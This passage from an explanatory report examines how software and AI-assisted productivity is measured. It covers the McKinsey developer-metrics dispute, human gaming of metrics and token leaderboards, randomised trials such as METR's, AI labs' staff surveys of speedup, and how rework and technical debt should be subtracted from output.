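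## What happens when the measure is used to judge people, as in the 2023 McKinsey dispute?

A threshold such as Anthropic's gives a company a stake in its own figures. Software companies have long given employees a similar stake by using productivity measures to help decide who gets a bonus, who is promoted and who is fired. McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* started the best-known dispute about this in August 2023.

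### McKinsey's proposal

McKinsey argued that companies measure software development far less than functions such as sales, and that they can't go on like this now that most of them depend on software. It kept the DORA and SPACE measures and added four more:

- Inner and outer loop time. The inner loop is coding, building the program and testing its parts. The outer loop is the other work of getting code into use, such as combining it with colleagues' code and releasing it. McKinsey wrote that top technology companies aim for developers to spend up to 70% of their time in the inner loop.
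- The Developer Velocity Index, a survey that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers.
- Contribution analysis, which assesses how much each person contributes to the team's list of planned work. It uses data from project-tracking software, adjusted by a proprietary algorithm.
- A talent capability score, which summarises the skills of the staff.

Contribution analysis was the most contentious because it concerns individuals. In one of McKinsey's examples, a company found that its most talented developers were spending too much time in design sessions and coordinating between teams, so it changed their roles to let them write more code.

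McKinsey reported that nearly 20 technology, finance and pharmaceutical companies had adopted its approach. The early results included 20–30% fewer defects reported by customers, a 20% improvement in employee experience scores and a rise of 60 percentage points in customer satisfaction. None of these measures productivity, and McKinsey did not compare these companies with others that had carried on as before. If the satisfaction figure refers to the share of customers who were satisfied, no more than 40% were satisfied at the start, and a company in that much trouble might have improved with almost any attention.

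McKinsey did warn against simple counts. It noted that developers can raise their commit count by making smaller commits, and that deployment frequency is not useful for judging one person because it depends on the whole team.

### The engineers' replies

Kent Beck, who created extreme programming, a widely used set of programming practices, called the article "absurd and naive". About two weeks after the article appeared, he and Gergely Orosz published a two-part reply, beginning with *Measuring developer productivity*.

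They described software work as a chain of effort, output, outcome and impact. Effort means activity, and impact is what the company gains from the outcome, such as extra revenue for the online shop when fewer customers give up while logging in.

Orosz and Beck argued that measuring near the start of the chain is easiest but also distorts people's behaviour most. A manager can easily count the hours each programmer spends coding, and programmers can easily raise that count by coding for longer. Profit is much harder to inflate, but it is nearly impossible to work out how much of it one programmer earned.

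Their main complaint was that nearly all the metrics McKinsey added measured effort or output. They classed DORA's metrics as measures of outcomes or impact. That is generous, because a team can deploy five times a week without changing anything customers do.

Beck had watched a measure go wrong at Facebook, where he worked for seven years. The company surveyed its developers about their work, and for a year the answers were useful. Then someone combined them into an overall score to make trends easier to follow, which worked for another year. Next, managers began to mention the scores in performance reviews. Finally, each manager's score became the average of their staff's scores, and each director's score became the average of their managers' scores. Directors pressed managers for better numbers and cut teams that scored badly, some managers offered staff a good review in return for a top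 score, and by then the company knew less about how its developers felt than it had at the start.

Orosz told a similar story about Uber, which built a dashboard that counted code changes per engineer. Engineers wrote about the same amount of code but split it into far more changes. Each change had to go through automated tests, so Uber's testing costs rose.

In *The Worst Programmer I Know*, the software consultant Dan North describes working at a bank that had begun to judge developers by the story points they completed. One developer, Tim Mackinnon, scored zero week after week. He never signed up for tasks of his own because he spent his days working with colleagues on theirs. The manager wanted to replace him, but North refused and invited the manager to watch the team work. The team kept Mackinnon and quietly dropped the individual scores.

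Suppose that five developers working separately would each complete 10 points a week. If one of them only helps the others, he has to make them 25% more productive, at 12.5 points each, for the team to break even. His own score is zero whether he makes them 5% or 50% more productive. North was sure that Mackinnon's effect was large, but he gave no figures for the team, and he plainly admired Mackinnon.

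North also answered McKinsey point by point in *McKinsey Developer Productivity Review*. He thought the company that sent its best developers back to coding had probably made a mistake, because such people are often most valuable when they help others. He objected to McKinsey treating chores such as managing test data as low-value work. An internet provider he had worked for once ran a test with real addresses and told 16,000 customers that it was cutting off their broadband. Pushing developers to spend 70% of their time in the inner loop leaves them less time to prevent such mistakes.

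North went a little too far when he compared measuring one developer's contribution to measuring that of a single piston in an engine, and said the question made no sense. Mechanics do test engines cylinder by cylinder to find the one that is failing, though not to measure how much each contributes. North himself recommends asking colleagues whom they most want on the team and why, which also assesses individuals.

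### Why executives keep asking

Beck recalled a meeting where a sales leader reported that the team had sold $520,000 against a target of $600,000, explained the shortfall and said what would change next quarter. The engineering leader reported that one feature had shipped and another piece of work was slightly late. A chief executive who spends more on engineering than on sales will reasonably want a better answer. Orosz and Beck accept that engineering leaders can't avoid questions about their teams' performance, and that if they try, McKinsey may answer instead.

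A company that stops measuring its developers still has to judge them when it decides whom to promote and, in a bad year, whom to dismiss. Without figures, it may favour whoever talks most in meetings. Mackinnon kept his job because someone who knew what he did all day was willing to argue for him. A helpful developer without such an ally could do badly with or without measurement.

Measuring outcomes such as sales makes gaming harder but does not prevent it. In the second part of their reply, Beck and Orosz described a star salesperson who held deals back until the end of a quarter and closed them only if they were needed to meet the quota. They also described a recruiter who persuaded every candidate to accept an offer, when most recruiters managed 70–80%. Several engineers later complained that their bonuses were a tenth of what the recruiter had promised.

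Beck and Orosz prefer to hold teams accountable for things such as giving customers something new every week and delivering the business results they committed to. Beck thinks measuring an individual developer's productivity is impossible, and that executives should get comfortable using their own judgement.

### How a reward can reduce the value of the work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the underlying problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked why so many employees receive a fixed salary even when their employer could measure some of their output and pay for it. In older models the employee had only one task, so paying more for output produced more effort. Holmström and Milgrom gave the employee several tasks, so a reward for one could draw effort away from the others.

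In the simplest case, an employee divides her effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first:

pay = fixed salary + α × measured output of task 1

If α is above zero, an extra hour earns her more on the first task but is equally tiring on either, so she puts all her effort into the first. If the employer needs both tasks done, it can be best to set α to zero and pay a fixed salary. This assumes that people on a fixed salary will still do a reasonable amount of work and divide it sensibly. Most professionals probably do, but an employer who doubts it has a stronger case for incentives.

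Real employees care about their work and don't completely abandon a task just because it earns no bonus. Suppose an engineer divides her week between writing code and reviewing her colleagues' code, and the value of the week is the square root of the product of her coding hours and her reviewing hours. She needs to do both, and an even split is best. She merges one change for every hour of coding, and the company counts the changes.

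| Pay | Coding hours | Reviewing hours | Changes merged | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Small bonus per change | 32 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Large bonus per change, with overtime | 45 | 5 | 45 | 15 |

With the large bonus, the engineer works ten hours longer and merges 125% more changes, but the company pays more and gets 25% less value.

Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), based on his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, applied similar reasoning to performance measurement in general. According to Code Arcana's review (2018), Austin concluded that incentives do harm whenever any important part of the job goes unmeasured.

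The harm may take a while to appear. If the engineer had started with 10 hours of coding and 30 of reviewing, the value of her week would have been about 17. A mild incentive that moved her to an even split would have raised it to 20. Her manager would see the count of changes rise and the team do better, and might reasonably decide to push harder. Further pressure would continue to raise the count but lower the value. Facebook's survey scores similarly had a few good years before the trouble began.

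An employer could measure the second task as well, but a count of reviews rewards an engineer for approving changes without reading them. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The bank could have made Mackinnon a full-time helper on a fixed salary and kept story points for everyone else, but then the others would have had even less reason to help one another.

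### Token leaderboards

In 2026 several technology companies ranked staff by how many AI tokens they used, and people called the resulting competition "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are a worse measure of effort than hours of coding, because an employee can leave an AI agent running after going home.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered the company's more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest token users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. Orosz calculated that these tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably pays much less. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis used for a single employee's bill, the total would be about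 $300 million.

The leaderboard disappeared in April, two days after the press reported on it. Users saw a notice that it had been taken down because data was shared outside the company, and Meta said that the employee had removed it without being asked. Orosz guessed that Meta had realised how much waste the ranking encouraged, though he was a little surprised that it took media coverage for this to happen.

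Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy token use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is true, a weaker engineer who spent as much might benefit far less.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, led some staff to run AI on trivial tasks. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon told employees their token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained that the employee was not using AI enough.

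Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a trial version that only some employees used. It officially told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. That could well be true, since people are slow to change their habits and a competition can get them to try a new tool. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, also admitted that the leaderboard had created extra costs, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

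*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their staff could use. Uber had spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months. A cap controls spending, but an employee near the limit may do by hand something that AI would have done better. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% said this was a poor guide to its real value.

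In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They alleged that Meta had used token dashboards, keystroke records and other data to help choose whom to lay off, and that this had disadvantaged people who had taken medical or family leave. Someone who takes three months' leave in a year will use a quarter fewer tokens than a colleague who works at the same pace all year. Meta replied that people, not AI, had made the decisions, as Ortutay and Olson (2026) reported in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*.

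The allegations are unproven, and a judge declined to block the dismissals. He pointed out that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...* (2026). Amazon's staff similarly had no way to check the promise that nobody would use the ranking against them, so it was safest to act as though someone would.

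### What this means for AI laboratories

Austin distinguished motivational measurements, meant to change the behaviour of the people being measured, from informational ones, valued for what managers can learn from them (InformIT, *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*). The same number can serve either purpose, depending on how people use it. Facebook's survey went from informational to motivational without anyone deciding that it should.

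Anthropic's staff survey and its count of merged lines both look informational, because the company says it doesn't reward lines of code. The figures are more likely to stay accurate if staff believe this. Beck recommends analysing data only at the level where people collect it, so that a team sees its own totals but its director doesn't see a ranking of teams. An AI developer that needs a company-wide total could follow the spirit of this advice by surveying staff anonymously and never breaking the results down by manager.

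Munis reports that OpenAI has a token leaderboard, and that the company's heaviest user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. OpenAI's later report on research acceleration relied partly on counts of tokens and of the hours that agents ran. If OpenAI's researchers left agents running to climb the leaderboard, as some staff did at Meta, both figures would rise. There is no public evidence that they did this, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

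Holmström and Milgrom's result also suggests that incentives should be weaker in research than in ordinary software work. The harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the less an employer should reward the part that is easy to measure. Much of a researcher's value lies in choosing good experiments and doubting results that look too good, and it may take a year to find out who did that well. A laboratory that promoted people for merged code or completed experiments would probably get more of both, but less of the judgment that makes them useful.

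Pressure on the company as a whole is harder to remove, because investors and regulators will use its figures whatever it intends. A company can give investors a high figure and regulators a low one, and so satisfy both without falsifying anything. Anthropic reported 45 times as much code per engineer in its stock market filing, but put the acceleration of research below a factor of two in its risk report. Both figures may be accurate, since they measure different things, but someone who read only the filing would get a very different impression of the company from someone who read only the risk report.

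Beck advises managers to ask, before attaching a reward to a measure, what a clever and motivated person would do to improve the number and how much damage that could cause. A regulator could ask the same about a limit. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI did a tenth of research tasks at AL5, the level on Anthropic's scale at which people do little or nothing. A company could stay below the limit by having someone approve each result. If approval takes two minutes and the task used to take an eight-hour day, the person does less than half a percent of the old work, yet the task could stay at AL4 indefinitely. To close this loophole, the law would have to account for how often the approver rejects or changes anything.

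Knowing whether a company is under pressure to report a high or a low figure also helps readers decide how much to believe it. If crossing a threshold brings burdensome obligations, a company's announcement that it has crossed is more credible than an announcement that it has not. But outsiders can't always tell which figure a company would prefer. A company that wants the government to restrain its competitors might welcome a high figure, even if it also brought the company new obligations.

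## Do people know how much faster AI makes them?

Employees may not know how much faster AI makes them, even when they have no reason to exaggerate. A company could instead compare staff who use AI with staff who don't, but programmers differ so much in productivity that any gap between the groups may be due more to who is in them than to AI.

### Why comparing people misleads

Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant published the classic evidence in 1968, in a study of ways of using computers rather than of talent. Most programmers then worked offline, handing in a job and waiting hours for the result. The researchers wanted to know whether it was better to work online, at a terminal that responded immediately. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one online and one offline. One program had to interpret algebraic equations, and the other had to find a way through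 a maze.

Working online saved time, but the differences between individuals were far larger. The slowest person spent 170 hours debugging the algebra program and the fastest spent 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, reported that the best and worst programmers in the study differed by about 10 to 1 on average. The later idea of the "10x programmer" comes largely from that figure.

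The 28 to 1 ratio is an unfair comparison because some participants wrote in assembler and others in a higher-level language, and because it mixes online with offline work. Writers who later tried to separate out these effects disagree about the remaining ratio. T. E. Dickey put it at about 5 to 1 in 1981, while Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete*, puts it at more than 10 to 1. Each person also wrote each program only once, so the data can't distinguish someone who got stuck on one hard bug from someone who is always slow.

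Even a 5-to-1 difference in programmers' output can make a comparison between AI users and non-users misleading. If most programmers complete 10 tasks a month and a few complete 50, ten AI users, two of them fast, will average 18 tasks. Ten non-users, one of them fast, will average 14. The users will look 29% more productive even if the tool has no effect.

The imbalance is not always due to chance, either. Third Bit points out that people who volunteer to try a new tool are often high performers already, and cites a two-year study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at a large IT organisation. The developers who adopted Copilot were already more active than their colleagues before it arrived. Viktoria Stray and colleagues, who ran the study, found no statistically significant change in how much code the adopters committed afterwards, although they felt more productive.

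Comparing the same people before and after they get the tool solves that problem, but the measured speedup then includes the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime. A randomised trial avoids both problems.

### The trial that found a slowdown

The best-known trial randomised tasks instead of people, so that each developer's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs to do on a large open-source project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They had worked on these projects for about five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that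 job with equal probability.

They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own working times and recorded their screens. The recordings let the researchers check for cheating and see how participants spent their time.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At that rate, a one-hour job would take about 71 minutes with AI, and the developers would think it had taken 48. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

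Because the study had so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But the developers' mistake about AI's effect is hard to attribute to a poor sense of how long tasks take, because their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual completion times (about 0.6).

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

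- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when they would have been faster without it.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and old, with over a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
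- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

It is less clear why nobody noticed. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter, though that is a guess.

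The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues say that AI could have sped up work on new or unfamiliar projects even then, and that better AI could speed up these developers too. For anyone who relies on surveys, the gap between perceived and actual speedup is the more interesting finding, but it rests on very little evidence, since METR knows of no other study that measured both for the same people.

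### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new recruits. In February METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

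Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, which was the trial's main problem. Some declined to take part, so the trial missed the people who expected the most from the tools. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

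A trial can miss a large gain entirely if developers hold back some of their tasks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 12 minutes each and makes no difference to the other five, so all ten take 11 hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 45%. If she keeps the first five out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

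METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it relies on developers' expectations that the missing tasks would have shown large savings, and such expectations were wrong in the first trial. But developers in the first trial expected to save only a quarter of their time. Someone who expects to save nine tenths could be badly mistaken and still be much faster with AI.

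Other problems were smaller. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and couldn't easily report how long either had taken.

METR has proposed several ways forward, each with its own cost:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, would make people more willing to follow the rules.
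- Fixed tasks would stop developers choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work.
- Randomising developers instead of tasks would also stop them holding tasks back, but even more people might refuse to take part. The differences between programmers would also make the result less precise.
- Tests of what agents can do alone, records of how people use AI, and better questionnaires don't need anyone to give up AI. They also don't directly show what would have happened without it.

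In January, METR (2026) tested one kind of record, 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff working with Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and a METR researcher compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower, which makes sense because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to Claude.

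An AI developer would find it even harder to recruit a comparison group. Its staff have some of the best AI tools, and asking researchers to go without them for a month would delay work the company cares about. As fewer people remember working without AI, more of them will have to imagine how long their work would take without it when they estimate their speedup.

### Trials that found gains

Most other controlled trials have found that AI coding assistants help. In the first well-known one, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with Copilot took 56% less time. In a trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues, 96 engineers did the same assigned task, and those with AI took about 21% less time, though with a wide margin of error. Cui and colleagues combined three trials at Microsoft,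 Accenture and a third company, covering nearly 4,900 developers in their ordinary jobs. They estimated that using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26%.

| Trial | When | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | a small program from scratch | 56% less time |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | 2022–23 | ordinary work | 26% more pull requests |
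| Google | 2024 | one set task | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | early 2025 | own tasks on a familiar project | 19% more time |
| METR, returning developers | from August 2025 | own tasks | 18% less time |
| METR, new developers | from August 2025 | own tasks | 4% less time |

The trials used different tasks and developers, which partly explains their different results. Writing a web server is a textbook exercise, and AI models' training data includes many examples. Programmers in that trial also started with an empty file, while the developers in METR's first trial were changing projects that were ten years old on average. In the company trials, less experienced developers gained more, and METR had deliberately recruited people who knew their projects very well.

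The choice of outcome may matter just as much. METR timed tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. The company trials counted pull requests, which can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. Counting lines of code in METR's trial could have suggested that AI sped developers up. For tasks of the same forecast length, developers added 47% more lines when AI was allowed. Those tasks also took 19% longer, so developers added roughly 24% more lines per hour.

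Counting has one advantage, though, because a trial with tasks fixed in advance will miss any useful work that people wouldn't have attempted without AI.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys of AI lab staff cover all of this work, but they rely on people's own estimates of their speedup, which were wrong in METR's first trial. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. One in seven thought their productivity had more than doubled.

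The sample was not random. About half the respondents answered posts on Slack, and the rest were the 31% who replied when the researchers messaged them directly. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The responses also weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have been too positive about their employer's product.

The wording is another limitation. The answers in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* included "I get 0–20% more done in the same time", so respondents were estimating the amount of work they did, not its value. They also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. If Claude was involved in 59% of their output, about 16% of their total output was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Excluding that work would reduce the gain from 50% to 26%, and counting it at half value would reduce the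 gain to about 38%.

Anthropic argues that the slowdown METR found may not apply to Anthropic's staff, because they say they keep for themselves tasks much like the large, complicated ones on which AI did badly in the trial. Choosing the right tasks surely helps, but METR's developers could also work without AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, and they used it in most of the cases where it was allowed.

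Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in April 2026, seven months after the survey, in the system card (a technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff had estimated how productive they were with the model compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. The geometric mean is an average suited to multiples, and the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4. In June, Anthropic reported that the median estimate from 130 research staff was also about 4.

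The reported gain from AI rose from 1.5 times in August to 4 times in March. Part of that rise could be real, because the models had improved a great deal. But Anthropic asked a different question of a different mix of staff in March, so nobody can say how much of the rise is real.

### Objections to the fourfold figure

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the system card gave neither the question nor a sense of how long people had spent answering it. Without the question, readers can't tell which of the four meanings of "uplift" respondents had in mind. If AI were as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, he would expect fully automated coding in a little over a year instead of four years.

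Greenblatt guessed that AI was worth about a 1.55-fold increase in working speed, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. He thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also give estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4. He says he has low confidence in his guess and doesn't derive it from data, so it shouldn't outweigh the poll just because it is more cautious. His objection to the wording doesn't depend on the guess.

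Anthropic has answered part of the objection. It published more about its method in a later system card, and its June article specifies that the estimate covers output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That should exclude extra projects, such as a dashboard nobody needed. It is still unclear what counts as output, and whether respondents kept the qualification in mind when answering a poll on Slack.

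The company also expects that the true figure in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. Earlier, when staff began using Mythos Preview, several claimed that it had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

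A separate survey of 18 staff supports the same conclusion. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

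One could estimate how much lower "somewhat" is by correcting the poll's fourfold speedup for the error in METR's first trial. There are two reasonable ways to do this. The developers in that trial took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and dividing 4 by 1.5 gives a speedup of about 2.7. Alternatively, one could subtract the 39 percentage points by which they overestimated their time saving. A fourfold speedup is a saving of 75%, and reducing this to 36% leaves a speedup of only about 1.6. Neither correction is very reliable, because both apply an error made by 16 people with early-2025 tools to different people with much better tools.

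Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 counts only AI's help with code. If AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, his basic formula gives 3.2 instead of 2.8. That is closer to the poll, but the formula counts every extra line of code at full value. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 would fit most of this evidence, and the poll can't narrow that range.

### Asking a better question

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value to test how much the wording matters. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Across three questions about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2.

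METR gives an example of how far a reported speedup can diverge from the value AI adds. Someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does the other 36 hours of work as usual. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so she can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9. But if the website is of little use to anyone, her week was worth no more than it would have been without AI, and perhaps slightly less.

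Asking about value is an improvement, but people find these questions harder to answer. METR designed two of its questions to have matching answers, but the responses didn't match well. For example, someone who says they would have needed two months to deliver last month's value without AI should also say that AI accounted for about half of that value. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

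METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 trial made its staff more realistic, but they may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. The same uncertainty affects any comparison between teams. If one team at a laboratory reports a value of 4 and another reports 2, AI probably helps the first team more, provided that both answered the same question and neither has a reputation for scepticism to maintain.

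A survey can also show whether AI speeds people up or slows them down when the reported gain is large. The developers who believed they had saved 20% of their time had actually lost time, so a small reported gain is consistent with no gain or a loss. A reported fourfold gain would still be a gain even if the error were several times larger than theirs. Trends in answers about speed are harder to trust, for the same reason as trends in lines of code.

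METR's findings suggest that a laboratory should ask about a definite period and the value of what the person delivered, for example how many months it would have taken without AI to produce work as valuable to the team as last month's. The laboratory should tell respondents to count the time they spend prompting, waiting and checking, and can ask separately which tasks they would have skipped without AI. METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, who may be better placed to judge what the work was worth. Greenblatt would put more weight on staff who understand the different meanings of uplift than on a representative sample, and would prefer an outside organisation to run the survey.

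People might answer more carefully if their answers had consequences. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but the question was hypothetical. METR suggests repeating it with some chance that respondents actually lose the tools.

A milder option for AI companies is to delay a new model by a few weeks for a randomly chosen half of the staff. This would measure the gain over the previous model, not over having no AI, but few people would refuse to take part. If the company also asked the staff with the new model how much it had helped them, it could compare their estimates with the measured gain and use the difference to correct its next survey.

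## How should rework and technical debt be subtracted from AI-assisted output?

Most trials and surveys count work as finished when a developer says it is or a colleague merges it, but some of that work later has to be redone. If a team merges a faulty feature in March and a repair in April, its count of merged changes rises by two, although the customer gets only one feature.

Rework is effort spent correcting or redoing work already counted as finished. Technical debt is the extra work that hasty or tangled code adds to later changes. Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, introduced the metaphor in 1992 while describing his work on financial software. Releasing code that isn't quite right is like borrowing, because it saves time now but slows later work until the team repays the debt by rewriting the code. Suppose the online shop's programmers copy the password rules into three places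 because that is two hours quicker than building one shared version. Each later change to the rules then takes an extra half hour. Four changes use up the two hours saved, so the shortcut saves time overall only if the rules change fewer than four times.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning adds technical debt that is hard to see in the code. For example, a shop might have a model that predicts which customers will return goods. If another team starts recording delivery dates differently, the predictions can get worse even though nobody has changed the model's code.

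### Reading rework from a code history

A project's history records who changed each line and when. A program can use this history, and the code itself, to calculate several measures of quality:

| Measure | How a program calculates it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | share of new lines that someone changes or deletes within a set time, often two weeks | counts improvements as well as repairs |
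| Defect rate | finds commits that fix bugs, then traces the repaired lines back to the commit that wrote them | has to recognise a bug fix, often from a short message |
| Duplication | share of lines in repeated blocks, for instance of ten or more identical statements | misses copies with small differences |
| Complexity | adds points for each branch or loop, and more when one sits inside another | assumes that a person has to read the code |
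| Warnings | counts suspicious patterns, such as a variable that nothing uses | includes false alarms |

Small choices in these calculations can reverse the result. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives the example of a project that merges 100 changes. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. Churn is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every change counts equally.

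### One history, four gains

Suppose a team's output rises from 100 units a month to 180 when it starts using AI, while the share that needs rework rises from 10% to 30%. Without the reworked units, output rises from 90 to 126, so the gain is 1.4 and not 1.8. If repairing each of those units also takes as much work as half a new one, the team loses another 5 units a month before AI and another 27 with it. That leaves 85 and 99, a gain of about 1.16. As a formula,

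net output = output × (1 − r × (1 + c))

where r is the share that needs rework and c is the cost of a repair as a fraction of a new unit. In this example the gain disappears entirely when c reaches about 0.82.

A company could also subtract only the repairs, which gives a fourth answer:

| What the company subtracts | Before AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| The repair work | 95 | 153 | 1.61 |
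| The reworked units | 90 | 126 | 1.4 |
| Both | 85 | 99 | 1.16 |

Subtracting only the repair work is fair when a small fix corrects the fault, because the customer still gets the feature. When the team throws work away and replaces it, it makes sense to subtract the discarded units, since the replacement will also be counted. If cleaning up the discarded work adds to the count too, it makes sense to subtract both the discarded units and the cleanup. A company whose count already leaves out repairs shouldn't also subtract the repair work, because the time spent on it has already lowered that month's output.

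### Why the first months look best

Suppose this team's faults take three months to appear, and it starts using AI in January. From January to March it merges 180 units a month, but the only faults found are the 10 a month from the previous autumn. Its net output appears to be 170, or 1.89 times the old 90, so subtracting faults makes AI look better than the raw ratio of 1.8 does. The reworked share also appears to fall, from 10% to under 6%. In April the 54 faulty units from January are found, and net output drops to 1.4 times the old level.

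This error would persist for as long as output grew steadily. If output doubles every three months and faults take three months to appear, each month's faults come from a month with half as much output, so the apparent rework share is always half the true one.

A company can avoid the problem by following each month's code for the same length of time and reporting the result only when that time is up. Choosing how long to wait is hard. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days of a merge came in the first week, which suggests that a month catches a lot of the fixes. But Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that protected much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years.

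### Projects that adopted Cursor and Copilot

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It dated each adoption from the Cursor settings files in the project and compared monthly changes in the two groups. Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings stayed about 30% higher and complexity about 42% higher, while duplication did not change significantly. Third Bit warns that a boost found in a four-week study may not last beyond those four weeks. A four-week study of these projects would have been misleading because it would have ended before the gain disappeared.

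He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple, or warnings to rise about fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed, so the numbers don't support the conclusion that technical debt erased the gain. They think it highly plausible that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

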